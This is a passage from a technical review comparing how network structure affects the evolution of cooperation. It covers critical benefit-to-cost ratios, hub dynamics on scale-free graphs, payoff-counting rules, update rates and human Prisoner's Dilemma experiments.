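
Both shortcuts are too low for the random regular graph because neither includes the effect of population size. Konno's value puts the two six-vertex trees in the right order, which mean degree cannot do. But it is almost ten times too high on the joined stars, because most individuals there are leaves whose only neighbour is a hub.

For graphs in which neighbours' degrees are roughly independent, Konno's value is about the mean degree plus the ratio of the degree variance to the mean degree. With N = 50 and the settings compared earlier, this is 6 for random regular graphs, 6.1 for Watts–Strogatz with β = 0.1, 6.9 for Erdős–Rényi and about 8.5 for Barabási–Albert. It predicts that Barabási–Albert graphs need the largest benefit, even though their mean degree is slightly lower. I would trust this as a guess about the order but not about the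 values. At this size, solving 1,225 equations is so quick that there is little reason to use an approximation.

### Do unequal degrees raise the threshold?

Fu and colleagues tested this prediction before the exact method existed. They simulated evolution without selection on each type of graph and recorded how many edges joined two cooperators, two defectors or one of each at every level of cooperation. They then used these counts to estimate the payoffs of competing neighbours and, from those payoffs, the fixation probability under weak selection. They checked the results against full simulations.

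With N = 100, w = 0.01, death-birth updating and summed payoffs, the critical ratio was higher on scale-free graphs of the Barabási–Albert type than on random regular graphs of the same mean degree. In a wider set of games at mean degree 4, the range of payoffs that favoured the cooperative strategy was largest on random regular graphs, smaller on random graphs and smallest on scale-free graphs, which is the order Konno's value predicts.

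Fu and colleagues attribute the result to an invasion barrier like the one Pinheiro and colleagues described, in which a lone mutant is likely to die out unless its descendants reach a hub. The simulations support this description, but I don't think the barrier fully explains the result, because a neutral mutant faces it too and still has an average fixation probability of exactly 1/N. The barrier can raise the critical ratio only by changing the conditions in which selection acts, for instance by keeping cooperators few and isolated for longer.

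The barrier helps to reconcile this result with the studies in which scale-free graphs appear very favourable to cooperation. Fu and colleagues let strategies mutate occasionally on scale-free graphs with b/c = 2, and found that the average share of cooperators was 49.5% under very weak selection and 12.3% under strong selection. But when they counted only the periods with between 10 and 90 cooperators out of 100, the share under strong selection was 59.6%. Cooperators rarely got past the early stage, but fared well when they did. Simulations that start with half the population cooperating skip that stage.

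Hubs also do less harm if individuals spread their interactions unevenly among their neighbours. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen and colleagues took a 30-vertex preferential-attachment graph with m = 3 and adjusted its edge weights until they had the same sum at every vertex, so hubs had many weak ties. The graph's mean degree was 5.6, but its effective degree, which replaces k in the formula for regular graphs, was only 2.47, giving a critical ratio of about 2.8. A hypothetical unweighted regular graph of the same size and mean degree would need about 8.3. A high threshold on Barabási–Albert graphs therefore depends partly on the assumption that hubs interact as much with each neighbour as other individuals do.

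### Changing one edge

To measure how much a single edge affects the critical ratio, Meng and Masuda calculated how fast the ratio changes when the strength of that edge changes slightly. They used this slope to predict the effect of removing the edge or adding a new one. This is faster than recalculating the ratio from scratch, which takes a time that grows as N to the power 4.75 with the fastest exact algorithm they consider. Once the original graph has been solved, calculating the slope for one edge takes a time that grows as N³.

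They also did the full calculation to check the predictions. In a Barabási–Albert graph with 100 vertices and m = 3, removing any one of the 291 edges lowered the critical ratio, and adding any missing edge raised it, as expected if density makes cooperation harder. This isn't true of every network. In a network of 62 dolphins, removing either of two particular edges, neither of them obviously unusual, raised the ratio.

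The slope predicted the effect of removing an edge well. Its correlation with the true change was −0.87 on an Erdős–Rényi graph and −0.86 on the Barabási–Albert graph, negative because the slope describes strengthening an edge and removal weakens it. For additions, a good prediction would have given a strong positive correlation, but the values were −0.55 and −0.36. The edges that looked most harmful when very weak therefore tended to be among the less harmful at full strength, partly because the ratio often peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell.

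The results matter more than the method for anyone comparing 50-vertex graphs, because recalculating directly takes little computation at that size. The results suggest that fixing the number of edges in Erdős–Rényi samples would reduce the spread in their critical ratios, though differences in how the edges are arranged would remain.

### A lower critical ratio is not always better

McAvoy and Allen (2019) argue in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* that ranking graphs by critical ratio does not show where cooperators do best. Researchers often call the graph with the lowest ratio the best for cooperation. McAvoy and Allen cite Peña and colleagues, who claim that such numbers put population structures in an unambiguous order of their potential to promote cooperation. McAvoy and Allen agree only that the order of the ratios is unambiguous.

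Their counterexample uses two irregular graphs with 50 vertices each, death-birth updating and summed payoffs. The first graph has the lower critical ratio, but at b = 10 and c = 1, where b/c exceeds both critical ratios, weak selection raises a lone cooperator's fixation probability more on the second graph.

This happens because, for a fixed cost, the fixation probability is a straight line in b. The critical ratio gives the point where the line crosses 1/N but not its slope, so a steeper line that crosses at a larger b can overtake one that crosses earlier.

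Two 50-vertex graphs from this section and the last show the same thing with averaged payoffs. Two 24-leaf stars joined at their hubs have a critical ratio of 2.57, and a random regular graph with k = 3 has a critical ratio of 3.27. The table gives the fixation probability of one randomly placed cooperator with c = 1 and w = 0.001, to first order in w.

| b | Two joined stars | Random regular, k = 3 |
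|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02001 | 0.01996 |
| 5 | 0.02004 | 0.02025 |
| 10 | 0.02013 | 0.02099 |

The joined stars are better for cooperators only when b is below about 3.4. At b = 10, selection adds more than seven times as much to the fixation probability on the regular graph as on the joined stars. Selection is weak on the joined stars because lines of descent meet quickly through the hubs. The value of t₂ is 4.6 there and 48 on the regular graph, so payoffs have far less time to affect the outcome. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their approximation, in which more unequal degrees shrink the effect of selection in either direction. A Barabási–Albert graph and a random regular graph could therefore swap ranks when b changes, even with the same update rule and way of counting payoffs.

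## How payoff counting and copying rules change the ranking

Under weak selection, cooperation tends to need a larger benefit on Barabási–Albert graphs than on random regular graphs with the same mean degree. In the best-known simulations, however, Barabási–Albert graphs support the most cooperation by a wide margin. Those simulations add up each individual's payoffs, let individuals copy only neighbours who earn more, use strong selection and start with half the population cooperating. Most of these choices affect the result, and some can reverse it.

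### The strongest case for Barabási–Albert graphs

In 2005, Santos and Pacheco simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma on Barabási–Albert graphs with 10,000 vertices. They set R = 1 and P = S = 0, and varied the temptation T between 1 and 2. Half the individuals, scattered at random, started as cooperators. In each generation, everyone plays every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Each individual x then looks at one random neighbour y. If y earned more, x copies y's strategy with probability

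(y's payoff − x's payoff) / [(larger of their two degrees) × (T − S)].

The denominator keeps the probability from exceeding 1. If y earned the same or less, x keeps its strategy. Everyone updates at the same time. Santos and Pacheco averaged 100 runs for each setting, ten on each of ten graphs.

Cooperation dominated on the Barabási–Albert graphs over the whole range of T. The textbook chapter *IV-4. Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), which includes code, reproduces the effect with 10,000 individuals and a mean degree of about 4. Its payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 1.1875 and c = 0.1875 (b/c ≈ 6.3). On a Barabási–Albert graph, nearly everyone cooperates after a few thousand generations. On Watts–Strogatz graphs with the same mean degree, defection prevails at every rewiring probability tested, including β = 0,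 where every vertex has exactly four neighbours. Pacheco and colleagues found the same contrast between scale-free and regular graphs with 1,000 vertices.

In 2006, Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco tested which parts of the Barabási–Albert construction promote cooperation. Growth without preferential attachment, where newcomers attach to existing vertices with equal probability, produced fewer large hubs and less cooperation, at a level Pacheco and colleagues describe as intermediate. Keeping the degrees but randomising the neighbours, as the configuration model does, also reduced cooperation. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, notes that these randomised graphs and Erdős–Rényi graphs still help cooperators, but less than Barabási–Albert graphs do. Cooperation still dominated when the number of neighbours was capped.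 Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco concluded that growth and preferential attachment together produce direct links between hubs, which sustain cooperation. The effect persisted in populations of only about 100.

### How a hub becomes a lasting cooperator

Take T = 1.5, a hub with 20 neighbours, and ordinary individuals with four neighbours each. Half of everyone's neighbours cooperate at the start.

1. A cooperating hub earns 10 and a defecting hub earns 15. An ordinary cooperator earns 2 and an ordinary defector 3. Both kinds of hub therefore earn far more than the individuals around them, simply because they play more games.
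2. Neighbours copy the hub. A defector who looks at the cooperating hub copies it with probability (10 − 3)/(20 × 1.5), or 0.23. A cooperator who looks at the defecting hub copies it with probability (15 − 2)/30, or 0.43. Defection spreads faster at first.
3. Success now changes the hubs' own payoffs. Once 90% of its neighbours cooperate, the cooperating hub earns 18. Once 90% of its neighbours defect, the defecting hub earns only 3.
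4. If the two hubs are neighbours, the defecting hub will sooner or later look at the cooperating one, and it then copies it with probability (18 − 3)/30, or 0.5.

A defecting hub therefore loses the cooperating neighbours its payoff depends on, while a cooperating hub gains more of them. Links between hubs matter in step 4 because without them a defecting hub can copy only ordinary neighbours, and few of those earn more than it does.

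The copying formula also protects hubs. Suppose a cooperating hub earns 2 and compares itself with an ordinary defector who earns 4.5. The hub copies the defector with probability 2.5/30, or 0.08. Between two ordinary individuals, the same difference in payoff gives a probability of 2.5/6, or 0.42. Because the denominator grows with degree, a hub is unlikely to copy a neighbour who earns only slightly more, and ordinary neighbours rarely earn much more than a hub.

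### Averaged payoffs

All of this relies on hubs earning more because they play more games. Dividing each individual's total payoff by its number of neighbours removes that advantage. With summed payoffs, the hub with 90% cooperating neighbours earned 18, while an ordinary defector with three cooperators among its four neighbours earned 4.5. With averaged payoffs, the hub earns 0.9 per game and the defector earns 4.5/4, or 1.125, so the hub can copy the defector's strategy.

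When Izquierdo and colleagues switched their Barabási–Albert simulation to averaged payoffs, cooperation quickly dropped to very low values. They also ran it with each individual playing only one random neighbour per generation, which makes the expected payoff equal to the average but adds random variation. The whole population defected after a few generations. Santos and Pacheco acknowledged in 2006 that dividing payoffs by the number of interactions affects the result.

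Whether payoffs should be summed or averaged depends on the situation being modelled. Summing suits cases where every contact is an extra opportunity, such as a trader with many customers, while averaging suits cases where individuals divide a fixed amount of time or effort among their contacts. Researchers who rank the four families need to specify which method they use, because the choice affects Barabási–Albert graphs far more than graphs with nearly equal degrees. It does not affect random regular graphs at all if the copying rule is scaled to match the change in payoffs.

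### Why adding a constant matters

In a well-mixed population, adding the same constant to every payoff usually changes nothing, since individuals compare payoffs and the constant cancels. On a graph with summed payoffs, it may not. If every game pays an extra amount a, an individual with k neighbours gains ak. The difference between two individuals x and y then changes by

a × (degree of y − degree of x).

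Adding a constant a to the payoff from every interaction changes the payoff difference between two neighbours only if payoffs are summed and the neighbours have different degrees. With averaged payoffs, everyone gains exactly a. With summed payoffs, subtracting 0.25 from every interaction lowers the total of an individual with 20 neighbours by 5 and that of an individual with four neighbours by 1, so the hub loses 4 relative to its neighbour even though no one has changed strategy.

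Masuda interprets a negative constant as a participation cost, h, subtracted from each player's payoff in every game. Such a cost is plausible because keeping up a social contact takes time and effort. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 before the cost is subtracted. He compared Barabási–Albert graphs with random regular graphs, both with 5,000 vertices and mean degree 8, using the same copying rule and the same initial half-and-half split of cooperators and defectors as Santos and Pacheco. Each result is the average share of cooperators over the last 200 of 5,000 generations, across five runs on each of five graphs.

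| Participation cost h | Where Barabási–Albert graphs have more cooperators than random regular graphs |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | As in the original studies, over a wide range of T |
| 0.3 | T from 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T from 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

On random regular graphs, the cost made no difference, which follows from the formula above. On Barabási–Albert graphs, the average payoff rose with degree when the cost h was below 0.24 and fell with degree when it was higher. Masuda also counted how often individuals changed strategy. When the cost was low, hubs settled on a strategy early and their neighbours followed them. Above 0.24, hubs changed strategy more often than individuals with few neighbours, and strategies spread from those individuals towards the hubs.

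In a mixed population, many games yield nothing, so the average payoff per game is much less than the 1 earned from mutual cooperation. A cost of 0.24 is therefore large enough to matter. There is probably also a feedback, because once hubs stop spreading cooperation, more games end in mutual defection and the average payoff falls further.

At costs of 2 or more, Barabási–Albert graphs appeared to regain their lead, with about half the population cooperating at every value of T. Masuda shows that this lead is spurious. Individuals with few neighbours lose the least, so they rarely copy anyone, and some kept their starting strategies for more than 300,000 generations. The final share of cooperators therefore mostly reflected the initial share. Any result in which the two are close is reason to suspect the same problem.

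A cost that grows with a cooperator's number of contacts removes the benefit of hubs, but a fixed total cost increases it. In a variant by Pacheco and colleagues, each cooperator divides one fixed cost among its neighbours instead of paying the full cost in every game. A cooperating hub with 20 neighbours then pays a twentieth of the cost per game, and the advantage of cooperators becomes much larger.

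### Temptation, noise and the starting share

In the donation game with participation cost h, a cooperator whose neighbours cooperate with frequency q earns qb − c − h per game on average. A cooperating hub therefore gains from its many games only if q exceeds (c + h)/b. Below that share, each additional neighbour lowers its total payoff. This threshold helps to explain the results of several of the remaining tests.

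Izquierdo and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a baseline in which b = 1.1875, c = 0.1875, payoffs are summed and half the population starts as cooperators. The last column gives the share of a cooperating hub's neighbours that must cooperate for the hub to benefit from its degree.

| Change from the baseline | Outcome on the Barabási–Albert graph | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% cooperation | 16% |
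| Averaged payoffs | Very low cooperation | Degree gives no advantage |
| 1% noise | About 50% cooperation | 16% |
| T = 1.375 and S = −0.375 | No cooperation within a few hundred generations | 27% |
| 0.25 off every payoff | Clearly less cooperation | 37% |
| 10% cooperators at the start | No cooperation in most runs | 16% |
| 20% cooperators at the start | Very low cooperation | 16% |

The chapter shows one run per setting, presented as representative, so the table is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

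The change in temptation lowers b/c from 6.3 to 3.7. This change is harsher than an equal rise in T in the original studies, because S falls too. Santos and Pacheco's 2005 game has S = P = 0, so a cooperator facing a defector earns as much as another defector would. Masuda notes that this game lies on the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, where S exceeds P. The dominance of cooperation up to T = 2 is therefore specific to a fairly mild version of the dilemma. In a donation game with b − c = 1, T = 2 would mean b/c = 2.

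The share needed does not predict the outcome on its own. Subtracting 0.25 from every payoff raises that share more than the higher temptation does, but reduces cooperation less. This is probably because defecting hubs also lose 0.25 in every game, whereas a higher temptation increases their payoffs.

Noise here means that an individual occasionally picks a strategy at random instead of following the copying rule. With 1% noise, half of those random picks are defection, so each cooperator switches by accident about once every 200 generations. This does little harm at an ordinary vertex, but a hub that switches while all its 20 neighbours cooperate raises its earnings from 20 to 23.75, and its neighbours start to copy it. Cooperation in the neighbourhood then has to collapse and recover again. Masuda describes similar surges of defection around hubs, although he expects noise to blur the effect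 of participation costs without overturning it.

The starting share of cooperators matters because it affects whether a cooperating hub earns more than ordinary defectors. If 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours has two cooperators among them on average and earns 2 − 18 × 0.1875, or about −1.4, while an ordinary defector can't earn less than 0. At 20%, the hub earns 1, but a defector with a single cooperating neighbour earns 1.19. At 50%, the hub earns 8.1, and hardly any ordinary individual can match it. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, describe the dynamics on graphs with very unequal degrees as coordination-like, meaning that the population moves towards full cooperation or full defection, whichever it is already close enough to.

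A lone cooperator cannot spread under Santos and Pacheco's rule. All its neighbours are defectors, so it earns S, which is zero or less, from each of them. Each neighbour earns T from the cooperator and nothing from anyone else, so every neighbour earns more than the cooperator and none copies it. This happens on every graph, so a single-mutant test with this rule would give all four families a fixation probability of 0 and rank them equal. The 1/N benchmark does not apply to this rule. If strategies had no effect on payoffs, individuals would copy neighbours with more connections, and if there were no payoffs at all, nobody would ever change strategy.

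### Why weak selection gives the opposite order

The starting point is part of the explanation. A lone cooperator has trouble reaching the hubs, while a population that starts with half cooperators already has some on them. Li and colleagues found that even under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over if it starts with more neighbours. But a cooperator placed on a random vertex of a Barabási–Albert graph will usually have few neighbours.

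The starting share cannot explain everything. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) measured the average share of cooperators, as Santos and Pacheco had, but used death-birth updating. They found fewer cooperators on graphs with unequal degrees than on graphs with equal degrees. The copying rule alone can evidently change the ranking, but it may not account for all of the difference here, because their main model averages payoffs, which already removes most of a hub's advantage.

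Under Santos and Pacheco's rule, a hub that earns more than its neighbours never changes strategy. But under death-birth updating, the individual at the hub is as likely to die as any other, whatever its payoff, and a neighbour's offspring always replaces it. With weak selection, the choice among those neighbours is almost random. A cooperating hub whose neighbours are still mostly defectors will therefore probably become a defector at its next update, before it can build up the cooperative neighbourhood that would give it a high payoff.

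A participation cost per game removes the advantage of Barabási–Albert graphs in Masuda's simulations, but under weak selection it has no effect on the critical ratio, even with summed payoffs and unequal degrees. To first order in w, the effects of separate parts of the payoff add up. The participation cost of a vertex depends on its degree and is the same whether its occupant cooperates or defects. If it were the only payoff, strategy would not affect success, and a randomly placed mutant would take over with probability exactly 1/N. The cost therefore contributes nothing to the first-order correction to the fixation probability.

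### When hubs update less often

Meng and colleagues found that the weak-selection ranking reverses if hubs update less often than other individuals. They kept the donation game, averaged payoffs and the death-birth rule for choosing whom to copy, but gave each individual its own update rate. They simulated a 98-vertex lattice and 100-vertex Erdős–Rényi, small-world and scale-free graphs, all with mean degree 6. They estimated each fixation probability from ten million runs, each starting with one randomly placed cooperator, at a selection intensity of 0.01.

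When all individuals updated at the same rate, the scale-free graph had the highest critical ratio of the four graphs and the lattice had the lowest. When each individual's update rate was 1/k, where k is its degree, the order reversed, and the scale-free graph's ratio was below its mean degree. When the rate was proportional to k, so that hubs updated more often, the order was the same as with equal rates but the differences were larger.

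The critical ratio is still t₂/(t₃ − t₁). The only change to the theory is that the coalescence times are calculated with each ancestral line leaving a vertex at that vertex's own update rate. The effect can be seen on a path of four vertices, where the two middle vertices have two neighbours each and the two end vertices have one.

| Update rate | Middle vertices' rate relative to the ends | Critical ratio |
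|---|---|---|
| 1/k | Half | 3.28 |
| Identical | Equal | 4 |
| k | Double | 4.55 |

Meng and colleagues explain the reversal with two joined stars. Cooperators first occupy one hub, then convert its leaves, occupy the other hub and convert the rest. While the first hub cooperates but its leaves still defect, the hub may copy a leaf and return to defection. If the hub updates rarely, its leaves have time to copy it first. In the pair approximation with identical update rates, a cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a defector does. With update rates of 1/k, the difference is greater than one, so more of the benefit goes to cooperators.

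This also offers a single explanation for the results in both literatures. Meng and colleagues argue that the copying rule in the earlier simulations makes individuals change strategy infrequently, as their own slow update rates do directly. The rule has this effect on hubs because its denominator includes the larger of the two degrees and because a hub can copy only a neighbour that earns more.

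Making hubs update slowly doesn't help cooperation on every graph. On a single star, no set of update rates can make selection favour cooperation, because cooperating leaves still have lower payoffs than defecting ones whenever they compete for the hub. The rates change only how often they compete. Different distributions of update rates changed the critical ratio most on scale-free graphs and barely changed it on random regular graphs and lattices.

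Meng and colleagues cite evidence that people differ in how fast they process information and make decisions. This makes identical update rates implausible, but it does not show that real hubs, people with many contacts, revise their behaviour less often than others. If they revised it more often, Barabási–Albert graphs would be even worse for cooperation in the model.

### A model without copying

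Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, compare all four families in a model in which individuals do not copy one another. Each individual's resources grow at an average rate μ but fluctuate at random with variance σ². Because growth compounds, fluctuations lower the long-run growth rate, which is μ − σ²/2 for someone who shares nothing. Cooperators put all their resources into pools with their neighbours, and each pool is divided equally. If N identical individuals all share one pool, their fluctuations partly cancel and everyone grows at μ − σ²/(2N). With the values used for the graphs, μ = 0.25 and σ² = 0.3, an individual grows at 0.10 alone and at 0.235 in a group of ten.

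In this model, defectors take from the pools without contributing. Stojkoski and colleagues made a random part of the population permanent defectors and asked how many of the others would grow faster by cooperating than by keeping their resources. In a large well-mixed population with these values, their formula requires at least 88% of the population to be potential cooperators. They then tested graphs with 2,000 vertices and mean degree 4, averaging over 100 graphs and 100 choices of defectors.

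Cooperation was most robust on random regular graphs, where it survived with the smallest share of potential cooperators. Watts–Strogatz graphs came next, while Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs were about equally poor. The main reason is the rate at which shared resources stay among cooperators instead of going to defectors. This rate was highest on random regular graphs.

This ranking resembles the one under weak selection but does not independently confirm it, because two very different mechanisms happen to favour equal degrees. Here there is no takeover from a single mutant, no competition for an empty place, and no payoff difference to imitate. The result does show that the success of Barabási–Albert graphs depends specifically on hubs earning high payoffs from their many contacts and on others copying them for it.

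### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Both the simulations and the weak-selection theory assume that individuals tend to copy neighbours who earn more. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) replaced this assumption with behaviour from an earlier experiment with people on a lattice. Some people mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and many were "moody conditional cooperators", whose choice depended on what they and their neighbours had done in the previous round. With this mixture, the model predicted the same level of cooperation on a network as in a well-mixed population.

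Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,229 people in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They placed 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16. Each person chose one action per round to play against all their neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and meeting a defector paid nothing, so T was about 1.43 on the scale used above. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with neighbours that changed every round.

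With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60% to 40%, and then more slowly to about 30%. The curves and the distributions of individual cooperation levels were nearly identical for the two networks. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they showed no such tendency, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had. The payoff differences that people saw around them did not predict their next choice.

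That last result is a problem for the hub mechanism, since hubs can spread their strategy only if others respond to their earnings. But the experiment did not fully test the mechanism, because participants saw their neighbours' earnings per link, not their totals. Even participants who always imitated success would have been comparing averaged payoffs, under which simulations do not predict an advantage for hubs either. Few participants had many neighbours, so the data also could not show clearly whether those who did behaved differently.

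A smaller experiment did find an effect of fixed neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argue in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments failed to find one because they did not meet the condition b/c > k, which comes from weak-selection theory for large regular graphs. Rand and colleagues used rings in which each person had k/2 neighbours on either side, and showed each person their neighbours' total payoffs.

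In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when they changed every round. In the second, 1,163 online participants played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It tested every combination of b/c = 2, 4 or 6 with k = 2, 4 or 6, with four groups for each. Cooperation became stable in the three combinations with b/c above k and continued to fall in the other six. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c was above k, and in those groups defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation again declined when everyone's position changed each round, so a high b/c alone was not enough to sustain it.

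The exact critical b/c ratio for a ring of 24 is somewhat higher than k, at 2.2 for k = 2 and 5.5 for k = 4. All three successful combinations still exceed it, although b/c = 6 with k = 4 does so only narrowly. This agreement gives the theory some support but doesn't show that the participants behaved as it assumes. Conditional cooperators, who respond to their neighbours' actions rather than copying the highest earners, might also form stable clusters if cooperation is worthwhile enough.

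The two experiments also conflict. For games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues use a generalised version of b/c, which is 5.67 for Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' payoffs. That is above the lattice's degree of 4 and the other network's mean degree of 3.13, yet cooperation declined on both. Rand and colleagues object that the larger study ran only one copy of each network, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions from the results. The objection is fair, because people on the same network influence one another, so 625 of them are not 625 independent observations. But the decline still needs an explanation, and it fits a broader pattern. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments...*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 people in 25 groups, 15 on fixed square lattices and 10 in which neighbours changed after each interaction.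 They note that recent experiments find much less cooperation than models predict.

Rand and colleagues used rings, which have no hubs, so we cannot infer from their results whether people would cooperate more or less on Barabási–Albert graphs than on random regular ones. Researchers could test this directly by showing participants their neighbours' total earnings on both kinds of graph, with the same mean degree and several independent groups on each.

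## Separating degree, clustering and path length

Changing m, p, k or β changes several properties of a graph at once, so a sweep of one parameter does not show which property affected cooperation. Rewiring a Watts–Strogatz ring, for example, shortens paths, removes triangles and makes the degrees unequal. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, argue that shortcuts stop cooperators from forming compact groups, but unequal degrees help them by letting some individuals play far more games than others. If both effects are present, cooperation could rise, fall or stay level as β increases.

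### Raising the rewiring probability

Varying β can show an effect on cooperation only if the payoff lets cooperators survive on at least some of the graphs. In the simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, defection prevailed at every setting of β.

In *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property*, Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) also summed payoffs but used the Fermi rule, a form of pairwise comparison in which individuals sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. They compared β = 0, 0.1 and 1 on graphs with at least 10,000 vertices. In the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector, the results approached those of a well-mixed population as β and k rose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, conditions became harsher for cooperators as k rose from low values. Clustering on an unrewired ring also rises with k, from 0.5 at k = 4 to 0.7 at k = 16, so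 the added clustering did not offset the effect of having more neighbours.

Pereira and colleagues compared fully rewired Watts–Strogatz networks (β = 1) with random regular graphs. Both have few triangles and short paths, but only the random regular graph has equal degrees. When every node had four neighbours, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma did better on a random regular graph than on a regular lattice. Random connections can therefore help cooperators under this rule even when every node keeps the same degree.

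Under death-birth updating and weak selection, β should matter very little. On a regular graph, shorter paths and lost triangles do not affect a lone cooperator's critical ratio, so β should matter only through the spread of degrees. For N = 50 and k = 6, Konno's rough estimate of the critical ratio (the expected degree of a random neighbour) rises from 6 at β = 0 to about 6.5 at β = 1, an increase of less than 10%.

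### Rewiring with every degree fixed

Swapping edges without changing any vertex's degree removes variation in degree from the comparison. In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2003), Masuda and Aihara used such swaps to rewire a ring and a square lattice of 3,600 vertices, keeping every degree at 8. They set R = 1 and P = S = 0 and varied T. Each individual summed its payoffs, then copied the highest earner among itself and its neighbours.

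The ring shows why local structure matters under this rule, for example when T = 1.7 and a long block of cooperators is next to a long block of defectors.

1. The first defector has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4 × 1.7 = 6.8.
2. The fourth cooperator from the border is one of those neighbours. Seven of its own eight neighbours cooperate, so it earns 7.
3. The defector copies it, and the block of cooperators grows by one vertex.

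If rewiring had replaced one of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours with a defector, the cooperator would have earned only 6, and the border would have stopped there.

For T between about 1.3 and 2.3, the final share of cooperators fell as Masuda and Aihara rewired more edges. At lower T nearly everyone cooperated, and at higher T nobody did, regardless of rewiring. The pattern was stronger on the ring, where clustering starts at 0.64, than on the lattice, where it starts at 0.43. It also appeared when cooperators started in small blocks of nine and when copying was noisy, although cooperation required a lower T with noise.

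Rewiring also made populations settle faster, whichever strategy was winning. At T = 1.1, cooperation spread more quickly from a starting share of 10%, and at T = 3, defection spread more quickly from a starting share of 0.5%. At intermediate values of T, populations on a ring with a little rewiring quickly approached a level of cooperation only slightly below that of the unrewired ring. Masuda and Aihara call small-world networks optimal because they count speed as well as the final level of cooperation. Someone who stops a simulation too early could therefore mistake faster change for a higher or lower final level.

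### Clustering or path length?

*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) separated the two with a pair of tests. Each population had 10,000 members, half of them cooperators at the start. The simulations covered 1,681 combinations of T and S, with 100 runs of each.

The first test reshuffled 1% of the edges of a lattice with degree k = 8, keeping every node's degree fixed. This makes paths much shorter but leaves about 97% of the triangles in place. The final share of cooperators was almost the same as on the original lattice under all four copying rules tested, so path length alone had almost no effect on the final level of cooperation.

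The second test compared lattices with random regular graphs of the same degree. At k = 4 the square lattice has no triangles, and the two kinds of graph gave similar results. At k = 6 and k = 8 the lattices have clustering of 0.40 and 0.43, and the results differed clearly. According to Roca and colleagues, this explains an older disagreement about whether clustering matters. The team that found no effect had used lattices with k = 4, while two teams that found an effect had used k = 8.

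In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, clustering made a substantial difference only when individuals always copied their highest-earning neighbour. Clustering had a negligible effect under Santos and Pacheco's proportional copying rule. Masuda and Aihara's result may therefore depend on the copying rule they used.

Clustering had a wider effect in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and cooperating alone gives the lowest (R > T > P > S). An individual who starts to cooperate in a clustered graph is often already linked to several of its new partner's cooperating neighbours, so it benefits from cooperating at once and the group can keep growing. In the snowdrift game, a group of cooperators raises the payoffs of the surrounding defectors more than its own and tends to break up. With proportional copying, clustering therefore increased cooperation in the stag hunt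 and reduced it somewhat in the snowdrift game.

### From Erdős–Rényi to Barabási–Albert

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007), in *Robustness of cooperation in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on complex networks*, studied degree heterogeneity using networks that range in steps from Barabási–Albert to Erdős–Rényi. With probability α, each new link goes to a vertex chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise, the vertex is chosen by preferential attachment. In their plots, α = 0 gives a Barabási–Albert graph and α = 1 an Erdős–Rényi graph, although their description of the model reverses the two at one point. They used α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, with 2,000 vertices and a mean degree of 4 throughout.

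The game had R = 1, P = S = 0 and a varying T, with summed payoffs and the copying rule of Santos and Pacheco. After at least 10,000 generations, the team recorded another 10,000 and sorted the vertices into three groups: pure cooperators, which cooperated throughout the recording, pure defectors, which defected throughout, and fluctuating vertices, which changed strategy. The average level of cooperation is then

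share of pure cooperators + share of fluctuating vertices × the fraction of time they cooperate.

The average level of cooperation doesn't show how many vertices have a settled strategy. For example, an average of 55% could mean that 40% of vertices always cooperate and another 30% do so half the time, or that no vertex has a settled strategy.

Cooperation fell gradually as the graphs moved from Barabási–Albert towards Erdős–Rényi. The pure cooperators formed several separate groups on Erdős–Rényi graphs, but a single connected group on Barabási–Albert graphs. That single group always included the largest hubs. As a result, many of its members had no contact with vertices that sometimes defected.

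In a separate test with 4,000 vertices, the team varied the starting share of cooperators from 10% to 80%.

| | Erdős–Rényi | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | Depends on the starting share mainly at high T; needs a minimum starting share as T rises | Depends on the starting share at every T; rises from zero as soon as there are some cooperators |
| Share of pure cooperators | Does not depend on the starting share | Depends on it moderately below T = 1.7 and hardly at all above |

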